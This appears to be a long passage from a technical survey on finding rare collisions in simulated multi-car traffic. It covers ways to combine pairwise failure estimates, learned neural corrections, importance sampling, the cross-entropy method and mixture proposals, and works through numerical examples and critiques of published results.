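The true collision probability can be lower than the largest pair value. Suppose the ego vehicle, alone with car 2, would pull out into a narrow gap and collide in 20% of runs. In the full scene, car 1 blocks the junction until car 2 has passed, so the ego vehicle never takes the gap. The true probability may then be close to zero, even though the largest pair value is 0.2.

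It can also be higher than the sum. Suppose a driving policy crosses safely ahead of car 2 as long as it keeps moving. If car 1 suddenly speeds up, the policy brakes halfway across, which is safe if nothing else is coming. With both cars present, it can stop directly in the path of car 2. Both pair values are zero, and all four rules also give zero, but a collision is possible.

A different formula would not solve this, because a fixed rule uses only the pair values. It gives the same estimate for any two scenes in which those values match, even if the cars arrive together in one and ten seconds apart in the other. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos also require that a combining rule give the same result when two actors swap their values. This is sensible for intruders of the same kind, but it means the rule cannot give more weight to the car holding up the ego vehicle. Trained combinations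 can use the whole state, so they don't have these limits.

### Why a defender takes a minimum and a tester a maximum

ACAS X takes a minimum over intruders, but a failure search that takes the worst case must use a maximum. The two rules are the same apart from the sign. If the utility of a situation is the chance of avoiding actor i, 1 − vᵢ, then

min (1 − vᵢ) = 1 − max vᵢ.

The actor with the highest failure probability has the lowest utility. A tester who copied the defender's minimum without changing the sign would therefore judge each scene by its least dangerous car, and one distant car with a value of zero would make the whole scene look safe.

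*Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections* describes the minimum over utilities as the more risk-averse choice. It is more risk-averse in that a safe actor cannot offset a dangerous one, but it can underestimate the total risk. If the two collisions in the earlier example are independent, the minimum reflects only the worst actor's collision probability of 0.2, while the probability of hitting at least one actor is 0.28.

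The two uses also differ in how accurate the estimates must be. ACAS X uses them only to pick the best of a few manoeuvres, and estimates can be badly wrong and still rank the manoeuvres correctly. A failure search draws disturbances in proportion to the estimates, so the ratios between them matter too. Good results with max-min in aircraft are therefore only weak evidence that a maximum works well for finding failures.

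### Turning the estimate into disturbances

The combined estimate, ṽ, takes the place of v in the sampling rule, so the search draws disturbance x with probability

π̃(x | s) = p(x | s) ṽ(s′) / Σ p(x′ | s) ṽ(s″),

where the sum runs over all possible disturbances x′, and s″ is the state that x′ leads to.

With exact values, the denominator would equal ṽ(s). Combined estimates are generally inconsistent from one step to the next, so dividing by ṽ(s) would give "probabilities" that don't add up to 1. The search therefore has to renormalise by dividing by the actual sum, as it does with a faulty table.

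In this example, two cars each have one possible disturbance, with probability 0.01. As in the left-turn study, at most one car is disturbed per step, so "no disturbance" has probability 0.98. If a car is disturbed, its pair value at the next step is 0.5; otherwise it is 0.001. Each car's pair value in the current state is then 0.00599, as in the earlier example with one dangerous disturbance. The table shows the result of each combining rule.

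| Rule | Estimate after a disturbance | Estimate after none | Total if divided by ṽ(s) | Chance of disturbing each car | Chance of no disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.501 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 42% | 16% |
| Product rule | 0.5005 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 42% | 16% |
| Maximum | 0.5 | 0.001 | 1.83 | 46% | 9% |
| Minimum | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.17 | 1% | 98% |

With the maximum, the total is 1.83 because the current estimate counts only one car's risk, while the average over next states includes both, since either car may become the dangerous one. After renormalising, the maximum leads to almost the same search as the sum. With the minimum, the undisturbed car always sets the estimate, so the search draws disturbances at their natural rates and does no better than plain Monte Carlo sampling.

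The sum needs no renormalising in this example, but only because the ego vehicle moves exactly as the pair tables predict. If it brakes for car 1 in the full scene, it reaches a different position relative to car 2 than the table for car 2 predicts. Then even the sum's average over next states no longer matches its current value.

Renormalising cancels any factor that a rule applies equally to every next state, such as a doubling of the estimate, so a sum above 1 does no harm. It does not cancel errors that affect some next states more than others. As with errors in a pair table, the tester can correct for these by weighting the runs, unless the combined estimate is zero where a failure is still possible.

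Corso and colleagues put their combined estimate into the sampling rule in this way. However, their five-car experiment used trained weights and did not test a fixed rule, so its results don't show how well a plain sum or maximum would have found collisions.

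## Learning a correction from the full simulation

A fixed rule uses only the pair values, so it lacks information that is in the full simulation. A tester can run the full simulation many times but cannot turn it into a table. A learned correction is a function, usually a neural network, that the tester trains on these runs to adjust the combined estimate.

*Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*, by Bouton and colleagues, adds a trained term to a fixed rule. In the left-turn study, Corso and colleagues instead trained weights that set how much each pair value counts in each state. They also trained a second network that estimates the failure probability without using the pair values.

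### Adding a trained term to a fixed rule

Bouton and colleagues took their idea from engineering design, where people often have an accurate model that is slow to run and a rough one that is cheap. A standard trick is to run the accurate model a limited number of times and fit a function δ to the difference:

accurate(x) ≈ rough(x) + δ(x)

In their version, the rough model is the output of a fixed rule, such as the sum or the minimum of the pair values:

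Q*(s, a) ≈ Q_lo(s, a) + δ(s, a; θ)

Here Q*(s, a) is the best total reward obtainable after taking action a in state s, Q_lo is the fixed combination, and δ is a neural network with weights θ. Each pair value depends on only one actor, but δ takes the full state as input.

Q* is unknown, so the program trains the corrected estimate towards a target it can compute. It takes an action in state s of the full simulation, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. The target is r plus the discounted value of the best action in s′, according to the corrected estimate. The program then changes θ to bring the corrected estimate for the action it took in s closer to this target. The pair values stay frozen, so δ has to correct the whole error.

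If the fixed rule is already right, training only has to bring δ to zero, but a worthless rule makes learning δ as hard as learning the full problem from scratch. The method therefore relies on the rule's error being simpler than the value itself. Bouton and colleagues do not prove that the training converges, and they warn that δ can settle on a poor solution. Because δ starts with random weights, it can also make a good rule worse at first. For users who trust the fixed rule, they suggest penalizing large corrections. That penalty would harm a failure search, because a coordinated failure that the pairs miss entirely needs a large correction.

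They also mention multiplying by a trained factor instead of adding a term. This would work poorly for failure probabilities, because an estimate that is wrongly zero stays zero whatever it is multiplied by.

### Results in fishing, driving and air traffic

The first test was the fisheries problem, in which adding up single-boat values had scored 12.62. Each season, a commissioner allows each of ten boats to catch 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the fish in its region, which makes just over a million joint choices. The stock's growth depends on the total number of fish, but the single-boat network takes only the count in one region as input. Each boat's correction network takes the counts in all ten regions.

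In the second test, a self-driving car passes a crosswalk partly hidden by an obstacle, with up to ten pedestrians nearby. The car chooses among four accelerations. It loses one point for a collision and gains one for a successful crossing, and the discount makes earlier success worth more. The researchers trained each method with many different settings and compared the fastest policies that had no collisions in 1,000 simulated crossings.

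| Problem and fixed rule | Fixed rule alone | With correction | Trained on the full problem only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisheries, sum (score, higher is better) | 12.62 | 13.9 | 13.7 |
| Crosswalk, sum (average time to cross) | 10.06 s | 9.84 s | 10.70 s |
| Crosswalk, minimum (average time to cross) | 9.65 s | 8.38 s | 10.70 s |

The comparison gave each method the same number of samples, where a sample is one simulated step. In the fisheries problem, each method had 160,000. The correction method used 100,000 on the single-boat problem and 60,000 on the correction. The baseline, a decomposed form of Q-learning with one network per boat, used all 160,000 on the full problem. In the crosswalk problem, each method had a million samples, and the correction method split them equally between the single-pedestrian problem and the correction.

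In the fisheries problem, the correction improved on the plain sum by about 10%, but on decomposed Q-learning by only 1.5%. The gain at the crosswalk under the minimum rule is larger, but zero collisions in 1,000 crossings is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.3%. Choosing the fastest of many collision-free policies also favours ones that avoided collisions by luck.

The starting rule still mattered after training. The minimum without a correction (9.65 seconds) did better than the sum with one (9.84 seconds). In principle, δ can turn either rule into the same best policy, but half a million samples were not enough to do so.

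Bouton and colleagues also tried smaller budgets, using 50,000 samples for the correction and the rest for the single-pedestrian solution. They compared the correction method with value decomposition networks, which learn the terms of a sum together on the full problem. At small budgets, both methods did much better than ordinary Q-learning, and the correction did better than value decomposition in most cases. The differences shrank as the budget grew.

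For crowded airspace, Li and colleagues used a weighted version, (1 − w)Q_lo + wδ, with the minimum over intruders as the fixed rule. They simulated a 10 km by 10 km area and counted near misses, meaning approaches within 150 metres. In the better of their two corrected systems, δ takes the four closest intruders as input.

| Take-offs per km² per hour | Near misses per 1,000 flight hours: no system | Minimum rule | Minimum rule with correction |
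|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.1 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 30.2 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| 40 | 57.6 | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| 60 | 85.5 | 92.3 | 17.4 |

In the densest traffic, the fixed rule did no better than having no system. It sent aircraft on detours averaging 7.7 times the direct distance, where they met even more aircraft. With the correction, routes averaged 1.6 times the direct distance. Some of this gain is unrelated to interactions between intruders, because the correction network also received the aircraft's destination and a reward for approaching it, and the pair tables had neither.

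All three are control problems, where the estimates only have to rank the actions correctly. The results are good evidence that the full simulation contains something the pairs lack and that a network can learn some of it, but they don't show that a network can learn it accurately enough to find rare failures.

### Weighting the pairs by state

For the five-car scene, Corso and colleagues used this estimate:

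ṽ(s) = w₀(s) v_base(s) + w₁(s) v₁(s⁽¹⁾) + … + w₄(s) v₄(s⁽⁴⁾)

The values v₁ to v₄ come from the four pair tables. The base network, v_base, takes the full state and learns the failure probability from scratch. It has two hidden layers of 32 units and a final step that keeps its output between 0 and 1. The weights w₀ to w₄ come from an attention network, which also takes the full state and has one hidden layer of 32 units. Its last step, a softmax, makes the weights positive and sum to 1.

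If the nearest car on the right is the only danger, the attention network can put almost all the weight on that car's table. If no table is useful in a given state, it can put the weight on the base network.

The design comes from *Attend, Adapt and Transfer* (Rajendran, Khapra and colleagues, 2015), which describes a way for a program to reuse what it learned on earlier tasks. The paper gives the example of a tennis player who learns forehand from one expert and backhand from another. For the video game Pong, the researchers trained one expert with the upper part of its side of the screen blacked out and another with the lower part blacked out. In the normal game, where scores run from −21 to 21, the experts averaged 9.2 and 8. An attention network that chose between them according to the state of the game averaged 17.2 after 250,000 frames of training. In another test, the network learned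 to ignore an expert that had been trained to lose.

In each state of Pong, one of the experts is nearly right, so the task is to pick that expert. But when two cars are both dangerous, each pair value covers part of the danger, and the true failure probability is often close to the sum of the pair values, which can't be produced by picking one of them.

The later survey by Corso and colleagues describes the correction differently. There it is a term added to a fixed combination,

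v(s) ≈ ṽ_fixed(s) + δ(s),

as in the work of Bouton and colleagues. As evidence that this works, the survey cites the five-car experiment, which used the attention weights, so the experiment doesn't test the additive form. The two forms also behave differently. A weighted average of probabilities is always a probability, but an added term can push the estimate below zero, and the sampling rule cannot use negative values. A tester who adopts the survey's formula has to limit the output in some way.

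### The training loop

Corso and colleagues trained the attention network and the base network together, using Monte Carlo policy evaluation. Each round has four steps.

1. Run the full five-car simulation several times, drawing disturbances by the sampling rule with the current ṽ in place of v.
2. For every state visited, compute a return G, which is an estimate of the failure probability from that state based on how the run ended.
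3. Average the squared differences between ṽ(s) and G(s) over all those states.
4. Change the networks' weights slightly in the direction that reduces this average.

Because the search biases the runs towards collisions, the return includes the importance-sampling weight for the rest of the run. For a run that passes through state sⱼ and ends in a collision at step N,

G(sⱼ) = [p(xⱼ₊₁ | sⱼ) / π(xⱼ₊₁ | sⱼ)] × … × [p(x_N | s_N₋₁) / π(x_N | s_N₋₁)],

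and if the run ends safely, G = 0. On average, G equals the failure probability from sⱼ.

The returns become less noisy as the estimate improves. If v is exact, the ratios cancel as in the proof of the sampling rule, and every run returns v(sⱼ).

Early in training, the returns can vary widely. Suppose a colliding run takes, at each of five steps, an option with natural probability 0.9 that the search picks only 30% of the time. Its return is 3⁵ = 243, even though the number being estimated cannot exceed 1. Such runs are uncommon, and the average is still correct, but one of them can dominate the squared error for a whole round. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022), which looks for dangerous sequences of perception errors, describes the same problem with long products: the largest and smallest weights can differ so much that the runs with small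 weights have almost no influence on the learning. Delecki and colleagues say the variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of random quantities, unless the proposal distribution is good.

### The ceiling on a weighted average

Because the weights are positive and sum to 1, the estimate always lies between its smallest and largest inputs. In particular,

ṽ(s) ≤ max(v_base(s), v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄).

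The driving policy that brakes halfway across for one car and stops in the path of another might have a true failure probability of 0.3 while all four pair tables give 0.0001. The tables then contribute at most 0.0001, however the attention network sets its weights. The base network has to learn the rest from full-scene runs alone, so solving the pairs doesn't help the tester with failures of this kind.

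The additive design allows a correction δ of any size but provides no additional information. If the fixed combination gives nearly zero, δ must still learn the value 0.3 from the same full-scene runs.

Overestimates of danger are easier to correct than underestimates, because the attention network can reweight the existing tables. For example, when a near car blocks the junction and so makes a far car's pair value too high, the network can shift weight to a table with a low value. The design needs the base network to add a danger that the pairs miss.

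The ceiling affects ordinary failures too. If each of the four cars has a pair value of 0.01 and at most one of the collisions can happen, the true probability is 0.04, but no weighting of the tables can give more than 0.01. Renormalising removes this error from the search, unless a disturbance changes how many cars are dangerous.

The base network fills the gap slowly when its weight is small, because the effect of an error in ṽ on the network is proportional to w₀(s). At a weight of 0.05, it learns a twentieth as fast as it would alone. The weight grows only where raising it would reduce the error, and if v_base is as low as the pair values, raising it changes almost nothing. Each network can therefore slow the other's learning. Rajendran and colleagues avoided half of this problem by training their base network on its own error, as if it alone had chosen the actions. The left-turn study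 describes only the error of the combined estimate.

### States the search stops visiting

The current estimate guides the runs that supply the training data. If the estimate for a state is too low, the search rarely visits that state and so rarely collects the data that would correct the estimate.

Suppose a disturbance with natural probability 0.01 leads to a state where the true failure probability is 0.5 but the estimate is 0.0005. For every other outcome, the estimate and the true probability are both 0.005. The sampling rule should pick the disturbance about half the time, but with the faulty estimate it does so only about once in 1,000 tries. Plain Monte Carlo sampling would pick it ten times as often, so the trained search is worse than plain sampling in this part of the simulation.

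The problem is mild at the start of training. An untrained base network of this kind usually outputs about 0.5 everywhere, and the five weights are about equal, so the estimate is at least 0.1 in every state. Where the pair values are low, the search draws disturbances at close to their natural rates. But only about one natural run in 900 ends in a collision in the five-car scene, so nearly all the early returns from these states are zero, which pushes the base network's output down. Because the network generalises, its output also falls in similar states that no run has visited, including those where two cars together would cause a collision.

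The estimate never reaches exactly zero, because every weight and every output of the base network stays positive. Corso and colleagues (2022) show that an estimate of the failure probability is unbiased if the proposal gives some chance to every failing run that can occur naturally. The trained search meets this condition even where the pair tables contain false zeros, so with enough runs it would correct itself. In practice, the correction is rare and abrupt. A visit to the underrated state gives a ratio of about 10 for that step alone, and the training budget can easily run out before the first such visit.

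One remedy is defensive importance sampling, which mixes the natural probabilities into the proposal. Corso and colleagues note that this bounds the worst-case variance. If a tenth of all runs use the natural probabilities from start to finish, and the weights use the mixture's probabilities in the denominator, no run can have a weight above 10. Mixing separately at each step gives a much weaker bound, because each step's ratio is limited to 10 but the product over 19 steps could still reach 10¹⁹. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* makes this point about such methods.

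Even including whole natural runs only guarantees that the search is never much worse than plain sampling. If a coordinated failure has a natural probability of one in 100,000 and a tenth of the runs are natural, those runs would produce it about once per million total runs.

The 2022 paper also trains several proposals and weights each run against their average, because a single proposal can converge on one kind of failure. In a scene with many cars, this would help if different proposals focused on different combinations of cars, but the method doesn't ensure this.

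### The five-car search

Corso and colleagues compared the full method (pair tables, attention weights and base network) with the same three baselines used in the two-car experiment. Their search could disturb one car per time step.

| Method | Share of runs that fail | Mean log-likelihood of failing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 0.0011 ± 0.0003 | −0.437 ± 0.069 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.0027 ± 0.0005 | −0.436 ± 0.041 |
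| Uniform sampling | 0.033 ± 0.002 | −7.374 ± 0.079 |
| Pair tables with learned correction | 0.222 ± 0.004 | −0.947 ± 0.145 |

The trained search produced failures about 200 times as often as plain sampling, 80 times as often as the cross-entropy method and seven times as often as uniform sampling. The paper reports 1,000 runs for each rate, but 1,000 runs cannot produce plain sampling's rate of 0.0011, and the error margins fit about 10,000. With 10,000 runs, plain sampling would have found about 11 failures, so the true ratio is somewhere between roughly 100 and 400, far more than chance would explain.

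The trained search does less well on log-likelihood. If the reported values are again averages per time step, a typical ten-step failure it finds is about 160 times less likely than one from plain sampling, whereas an exact estimate would make the two equally likely. The error margins are wide, so the factor could be under ten or in the thousands. The failures are still much more plausible than those from uniform sampling.

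The failure rate rose from 0.167 in the two-car experiment to 0.222 in this one, which is surprising because collisions are naturally rarer with five cars. One possible reason is that the training corrected errors from the coarse grid as well as from the split. The base network takes the cars' actual positions and speeds, and full-scene runs show where the tables are wrong, whatever the cause. The starting positions in the two experiments may also differ in how dangerous they are.

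The experiment doesn't show which part of the method produced the gain. Corso and colleagues did not run the search with a plain sum or maximum of the pair tables. This uncorrected split might account for much of the improvement here, since a table alone had raised the failure rate about 21-fold in the two-car scene. They also did not run the search with the base network alone, which would have shown what the pair tables contribute.

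They also had no exact solution to compare with, although a joint table for three cars would have been small enough to store. With that table, they could have measured the corrected estimate's error in each state and checked whether the error was largest where two cars together cause the collision.

Finally, the paper does not count coordinated failures, which require disturbances to more than one car. The one five-car collision it illustrates depends on a single car's misleading turn signal. The data for a count were available, because the average log-likelihood for each method comes from 100 failing runs. At a failure rate of 0.0011, plain sampling needs about 90,000 runs to produce 100 failures, and those failures are a fair sample of what goes wrong in this scene. If 20 of them had needed disturbances to two cars, compared with two of the 100 from the trained search, that would have shown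 directly that the trained search was missing coordinated failures. Without such a count, the trained search's failure rate of 0.222 could come almost entirely from collisions that one car can cause.

The paper doesn't give the number of training runs either, so we don't know how much training the 0.222 took. It leaves two uses of the trained search to future work: estimating the failure probability and reading the attention weights to learn why failures happen. A high weight on the base network doesn't necessarily mark states where the pairs are not enough. In one of the experiments by Rajendran and colleagues, the base network gradually copied the useful experts and ended up with a high weight everywhere. A tester would also have to check that the base network disagrees with the pair values.

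### Later tests of the design

A year later, Corso's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (2021), tested the split on a gridworld, a simple game on a board of squares, with several adversaries. Combining the separately solved subproblems performed better than learning the whole task from scratch. This supports the value of the pair solutions, though a gridworld is much simpler than traffic.

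*Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) applies the attention design to retesting a system after each change, which engineers usually do from scratch. It replaces the pair values with the solutions for earlier versions and uses a base network for whatever is new. In one scene, a car with a blind spot approaches a pedestrian, and the blind spot shrinks from 30 to 6 degrees over ten versions of the car. For some versions, reusing the old solutions matched a search from scratch with less than a tenth of the training.

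When the old solutions fitted the new task badly, as on a set of gridworlds with different walls and rewards, the design needed more training steps than starting from scratch. Corso and Kochenderfer fixed this by training two linear transformations for each old solution, one applied to the state before the lookup and one to the resulting values. Training then took up to 50% fewer steps than starting from scratch.

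Both additions would be useful for pair values. A transformation of the output removes the ceiling, because it can scale a value up. A transformation of the input could look up the second car at a position that allows for the delay the first car causes. But both of their scenes have a single adversary, so they did not try either addition on combining actors.

Corso and colleagues' 2022 method drops both the grid and the split by actor. They demonstrate it on an inverted pendulum, which has no other actors.

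## Drawing disturbances one actor at a time or independently

The pair tables reduce the number of states, but the full scene still has 2,401 possible joint disturbances at every step. A tester can let only one actor depart from normal behaviour at each step, or give each actor its own proposal distribution and draw from each independently. The second option replaces a list of 2,401 probabilities with four lists of seven.

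### One disturbed car per time step

Corso and colleagues disturbed only one car per step, which left 28 choices in the five-car scene. Only 25 of these are distinct, because each car's list of seven includes "no disturbance".

A search that disturbs only one car per step can still disturb different cars at different steps, which for many failures works almost as well as disturbing them in the same step. If a collision needs misleading turn signals from two cars, the search can toggle one signal at one step and the other at the next, and both then stay on. Delaying a single medium slowdown by one step (0.18 seconds) changes the car's later position by about five centimetres.

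The search can no longer produce sustained braking by two cars at once. If two cars both brake hard for ten steps, each ends up 5.4 m/s slower than normal. If they have to take turns, each loses only 2.7 m/s in the same time. The paper's probability model already makes long braking extremely unlikely because it draws the disturbance at each step independently of earlier steps, but real drivers brake for longer than a single 0.18-second step.

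With four independent cars, the chance that two or more depart from normal behaviour in the same step is about 0.0033, found by subtracting the chance of no disturbance (0.9074) and of exactly one (0.0893) from 1. The undisturbed run shown in the paper lasts 7.02 seconds, or 39 steps. Over 40 steps, the probability of at least one such overlap is 1 − 0.99665⁴⁰, or about 12.5%. With ten cars it would be about 60%, so the restriction to one actor at a time excludes more as the scene gets larger.

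For finding kinds of failure, this may matter little, since most of the excluded runs have a near twin in which one disturbance comes a step later. For estimating the failure probability, it matters more. The true probability has two parts:

P(failure) = P(failure without any overlap) + P(failure with an overlap).

The restricted search never produces a run from the second part. Importance-sampling weights can correct for runs that are drawn too often or too rarely, but they can't account for runs that are never drawn, so on average the estimate equals the first part alone. Suppose that one in 1,000 runs without an overlap fails, and three in 1,000 runs with an overlap fail. The true failure probability over 40 steps is then 0.875 × 0.001 + 0.125 × 0.003 = 0.00125, but the estimate averages 0.000875, which is 30% too low. Adding more runs makes the estimate more precise but does not remove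 this error.

Rescaling the allowed probabilities so that they sum to 1 would raise the estimate to 0.001. That would be correct if two cars never misbehaved at once, but here it is still 20% too low. Adding the whole 12.5% to the estimate gives a valid upper bound, but it is too loose to be useful when the failure rate is around one in 1,000.

Corso and colleagues do not say how they assigned natural probabilities to the 28 choices. They also appear to have applied the restriction to the whole scene, including in the plain Monte Carlo baseline. If so, we cannot tell from the two failure rates how many failures the restriction removed.

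### Changing the odds for one car and leaving the rest alone

A small change to the restriction removes the bias. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) also single out at most one vehicle per step, but they let all the others keep their natural random behaviour, so two vehicles can still do something unusual at the same moment.

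They simulated a self-driving car on a highway. Every second, each surrounding vehicle chooses one of 33 manoeuvres: 31 accelerations, a left lane change and a right lane change. The natural probability of each manoeuvre comes from recorded driving in Michigan.

1. For each manoeuvre u of each vehicle, multiply its natural probability p(u) by c(u), an estimate of the probability that it leads to a crash with the self-driving car.
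2. Add up these products for each vehicle and pick the vehicle with the largest total.
3. Draw that vehicle's manoeuvre from q(u) = ε p(u) + (1 − ε) p(u) c(u) / Σ p(u′) c(u′).
4. Draw every other vehicle's manoeuvre from its natural probabilities.

The estimate c(u) covers one vehicle at a time and uses a simple stand-in for the self-driving car, so it serves the same purpose as a pair value. The last term of q is the sampling rule from the left-turn study, applied to one vehicle. The constant ε, set between 0.1 and 0.5 in the tests, ensures that q can still sample every natural manoeuvre, even where c(u) is wrongly zero.

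Feng and colleagues tested two driving policies in runs of 400 metres. For the same precision, testing one policy took 87,400 runs instead of 43.9 million, roughly 500 times fewer, and testing the other took 23,200 instead of 141 million, roughly 6,000 times fewer. For the second policy, the weighted rate of each of five crash types matched its rate in natural simulation within the precision of the test.

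The search changed the odds for only about 1.6% of the manoeuvres near the car. One reason this works so well is that the variance of the estimate depends on how many random choices the tester alters. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal proposal f to the actual proposal q, meaning the average of log(f/q) over runs drawn from f. It is zero when the two are identical. Feng and colleagues cite a lower bound on the variance of one weighted run, relative to the squared failure probability:

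relative variance ≥ exp(D) − 1.

If both distributions factor by car and step, D is a sum over cars and steps. Suppose each altered choice adds 0.1 to D. Altering four cars for 19 steps gives D = 7.6 and a relative variance of at least 2,000, so an estimate with a 10% standard error needs at least 200,000 runs. Altering one car per step gives D = 1.9 and lowers that minimum to about 570 runs. The saving holds only if the unaltered cars have little influence on the crash, because otherwise their randomness adds variance.

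Suppose a coordinated failure, such as a crash, needs rare manoeuvres from two vehicles in the same second, each with natural probability 0.001. If the search raises one of these probabilities to 0.5, the combination comes up once in 2,000 tries instead of once in a million. But if neither manoeuvre looks dangerous by itself, the search raises neither probability, and the crash stays as rare as in plain sampling.

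A search that picks one vehicle at a time can find failures that involve two, because it can pick different vehicles over several seconds. In one crash that Feng and colleagues show, the self-driving car changes lanes to avoid a vehicle cutting in and then hits another vehicle that is also cutting in. They don't report how many of their crashes were of this kind.

### How the cross-entropy method tunes a proposal

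Independent proposals change the odds for all actors at once. The usual way to tune them is the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits the parameters of a family of distributions to the most dangerous runs. This method was one of the baselines in the left-turn study. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes a version for traffic.

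1. Start from the natural distribution, or something close to it.
2. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal and score each by a measure of safety, such as the shortest time to collision.
3. Set a temporary threshold that only the most dangerous runs pass, typically the worst 1% to 20%. Once that many runs are real failures, use the definition of failure as the threshold.
4. Give each run that passes its importance-sampling weight.
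5. Choose new parameters that make the weighted runs as likely as possible.
6. Repeat from step 2.

The temporary threshold lets the search make progress before it has found a failure. *Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo* (2021) describes the same gradual approach to the final level. For common families of distributions, step 5 sets the average of X under the new proposal equal to its weighted average in the sample, a rule given in *Adaptive importance sampling for control and inference* (2015). If a car brakes in runs that carry 70% of the weight, its new braking probability is 0.7.

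### What a product of separate distributions keeps

A product-form proposal draws each actor's disturbance independently: q(x) = q₁(x₁) × q₂(x₂) × … × qₘ(xₘ). Step 5 looks for the member of this family with the smallest divergence from f. For a product, the divergence is

D = Σ f(x) log f(x) − Σᵢ Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) log qᵢ(xᵢ),

where fᵢ is actor i's marginal distribution in failing runs: how often it makes each disturbance, whatever the others do. The first sum doesn't depend on q. Each remaining term involves only one actor and is smallest when qᵢ = fᵢ. The best product-form proposal therefore copies each actor's marginal probabilities and discards everything about which disturbances go together.

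Drawing each actor's disturbances independently sometimes loses nothing important. Suppose two cars each brake independently with natural probability 0.01, and they collide exactly when both brake. Both cars brake in every failing run, so both marginals are 1. The proposal then makes both cars brake in every draw, so every draw is a failure with weight 0.0001, which is the exact failure probability.

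The tester still has to find an example first, which takes about 10,000 natural draws on average without guidance. A graded measure of safety shortens the search, provided it reflects partial progress. In the toy problem where |x₀| and x₁ must both reach 3, separate searches make no measurable progress, but the cross-entropy method draws both disturbances in the same run. In the most dangerous tenth of natural runs, |x₀| and x₁ both exceed about 0.76, so refitting the proposal to those runs already makes failure more likely. Independent draws can therefore reach coordinated failures that separate searches miss.

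O'Kelly and colleagues found something similar in simulated highway traffic. Their scene had five vehicles around the ego vehicle, and their proposal was a product of separate distributions for positions, angles, speeds and the settings that control how the other vehicles drive. After tuning, it placed the other vehicles so that they boxed in the ego vehicle and made the trailing ones 20% faster. A product can represent this arrangement because each vehicle only has to be in its own place.

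The tuned proposal produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling for one driving policy and up to 18 times as many for another. Tuning for the first policy took 500,000 runs, in 100 rounds of 5,000. The final 100,000 runs then gave a standard error of 8.9 in a million for the rarest events, compared with 14.1 in a million for 100,000 plain runs. Using all 600,000 runs for plain sampling would have brought the error below 6 in a million. For the second policy, 20,000 tuning runs were enough for the search to outperform plain sampling, even with those runs counted.

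### When exactly one actor must misbehave

Now suppose the ego vehicle pulls out when at least one of two approaching cars brakes. It crosses safely if both brake, but if only one does, the other car hits it. If neither brakes, it waits. When each car brakes independently with a natural probability of 0.01, the failure probability is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198.

In half the failing runs only the first car brakes, and in the other half only the second does. Both marginals are 0.5, so the best product-form proposal makes each car brake independently with probability 0.5. Both cars brake in a quarter of its draws and neither brakes in another quarter, so half the draws match no failing run. More training doesn't help, because no other product-form proposal has a smaller divergence from f, the distribution of failing runs.

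The loss is modest for a single pair of cars. Plain sampling produces a failure in only 2% of draws, and the product-form estimate has about a fiftieth of plain sampling's variance. The loss grows when a failure requires several such coincidences. If ten independent pairs must each have exactly one braking car, the fair coins produce a failure once in 1,024 draws on average.

Doerr and Krejca (2023), in *Bivariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms Can Find an Exponential Number of Optima*, study a related problem, finding strings of bits in which every pair matches, either 00 or 11. With 100 bits, there are 2⁵⁰ solutions. They prove that a model with independent bits either almost never produces a solution or draws nearly all its strings from close around one particular string. Similarly, a traffic search that draws disturbances independently either wastes most of its runs or settles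 on one pattern.

### Why settling on one pattern makes the estimate too low

In the example with two cars, suppose an early batch contains only collisions in which car 1 brakes. The refitted proposal might make car 1 brake 99% of the time and car 2 only 1%. Nearly every run then fails, and each failure in which car 1 brakes has a weight of about 0.0101. Runs in which only car 2 brakes come up once in 10,000 draws on average, and each has a weight of 99.

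In a test of 1,000 runs, the tester has a 90% chance of never seeing the second pattern. The estimate is then about 0.0099, half the true value, with an apparent error of only half a percent. If the second pattern does appear, it usually appears once and raises the estimate to about 0.109, more than five times the true value. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many tests, but a single test will probably give half the true value.

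Delecki and colleagues saw this with a pendulum that can fall left or right. Their version of the cross-entropy method pushed it in only one direction, and its estimates were 54% too low on average. Missing one of two equally likely falls would make them about 50% too low.

The highway study by O'Kelly and colleagues may show a milder form of this problem. For the policy that needed fewer tuning runs, their estimate was lower than the plain sampling estimate at all four danger thresholds. At one threshold, their estimate was 19 in 100,000, and plain sampling gave 43 in 100,000. This could be chance, because the four comparisons share the same runs and the errors are large, but a proposal that undersamples some failures would produce the same pattern.

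Defensive importance sampling reduces this danger. In the two-car example, drawing a tenth of the runs from the natural probabilities lowers the chance of missing the second pattern in 1,000 runs from 90% to 34%, and lowers that pattern's weight from 99 to about 9. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which uses the cross-entropy method to find rare language model errors, includes the same safeguard.

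### Mixtures of proposals

A mixture avoids the wasted draws by keeping several proposals and choosing one for each run. For the two cars, one component makes only car 1 brake and the other makes only car 2 brake. If the search picks each with probability 0.5, every draw produces a failure and every weight is 0.0099/0.5 = 0.0198, which is the exact failure probability.

Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, explain why the search has to pick a mixture component before it draws the run. Their example is a system that fails if disturbances stay near +1 throughout or near −1 throughout. Averaging the two patterns gives disturbances centred on zero, which cause no failure. The same applies to actors, because a search that chose a component separately for each car would again draw the cars' disturbances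 independently. As in defensive sampling, the denominator of the weight is the run's total probability under the mixture.

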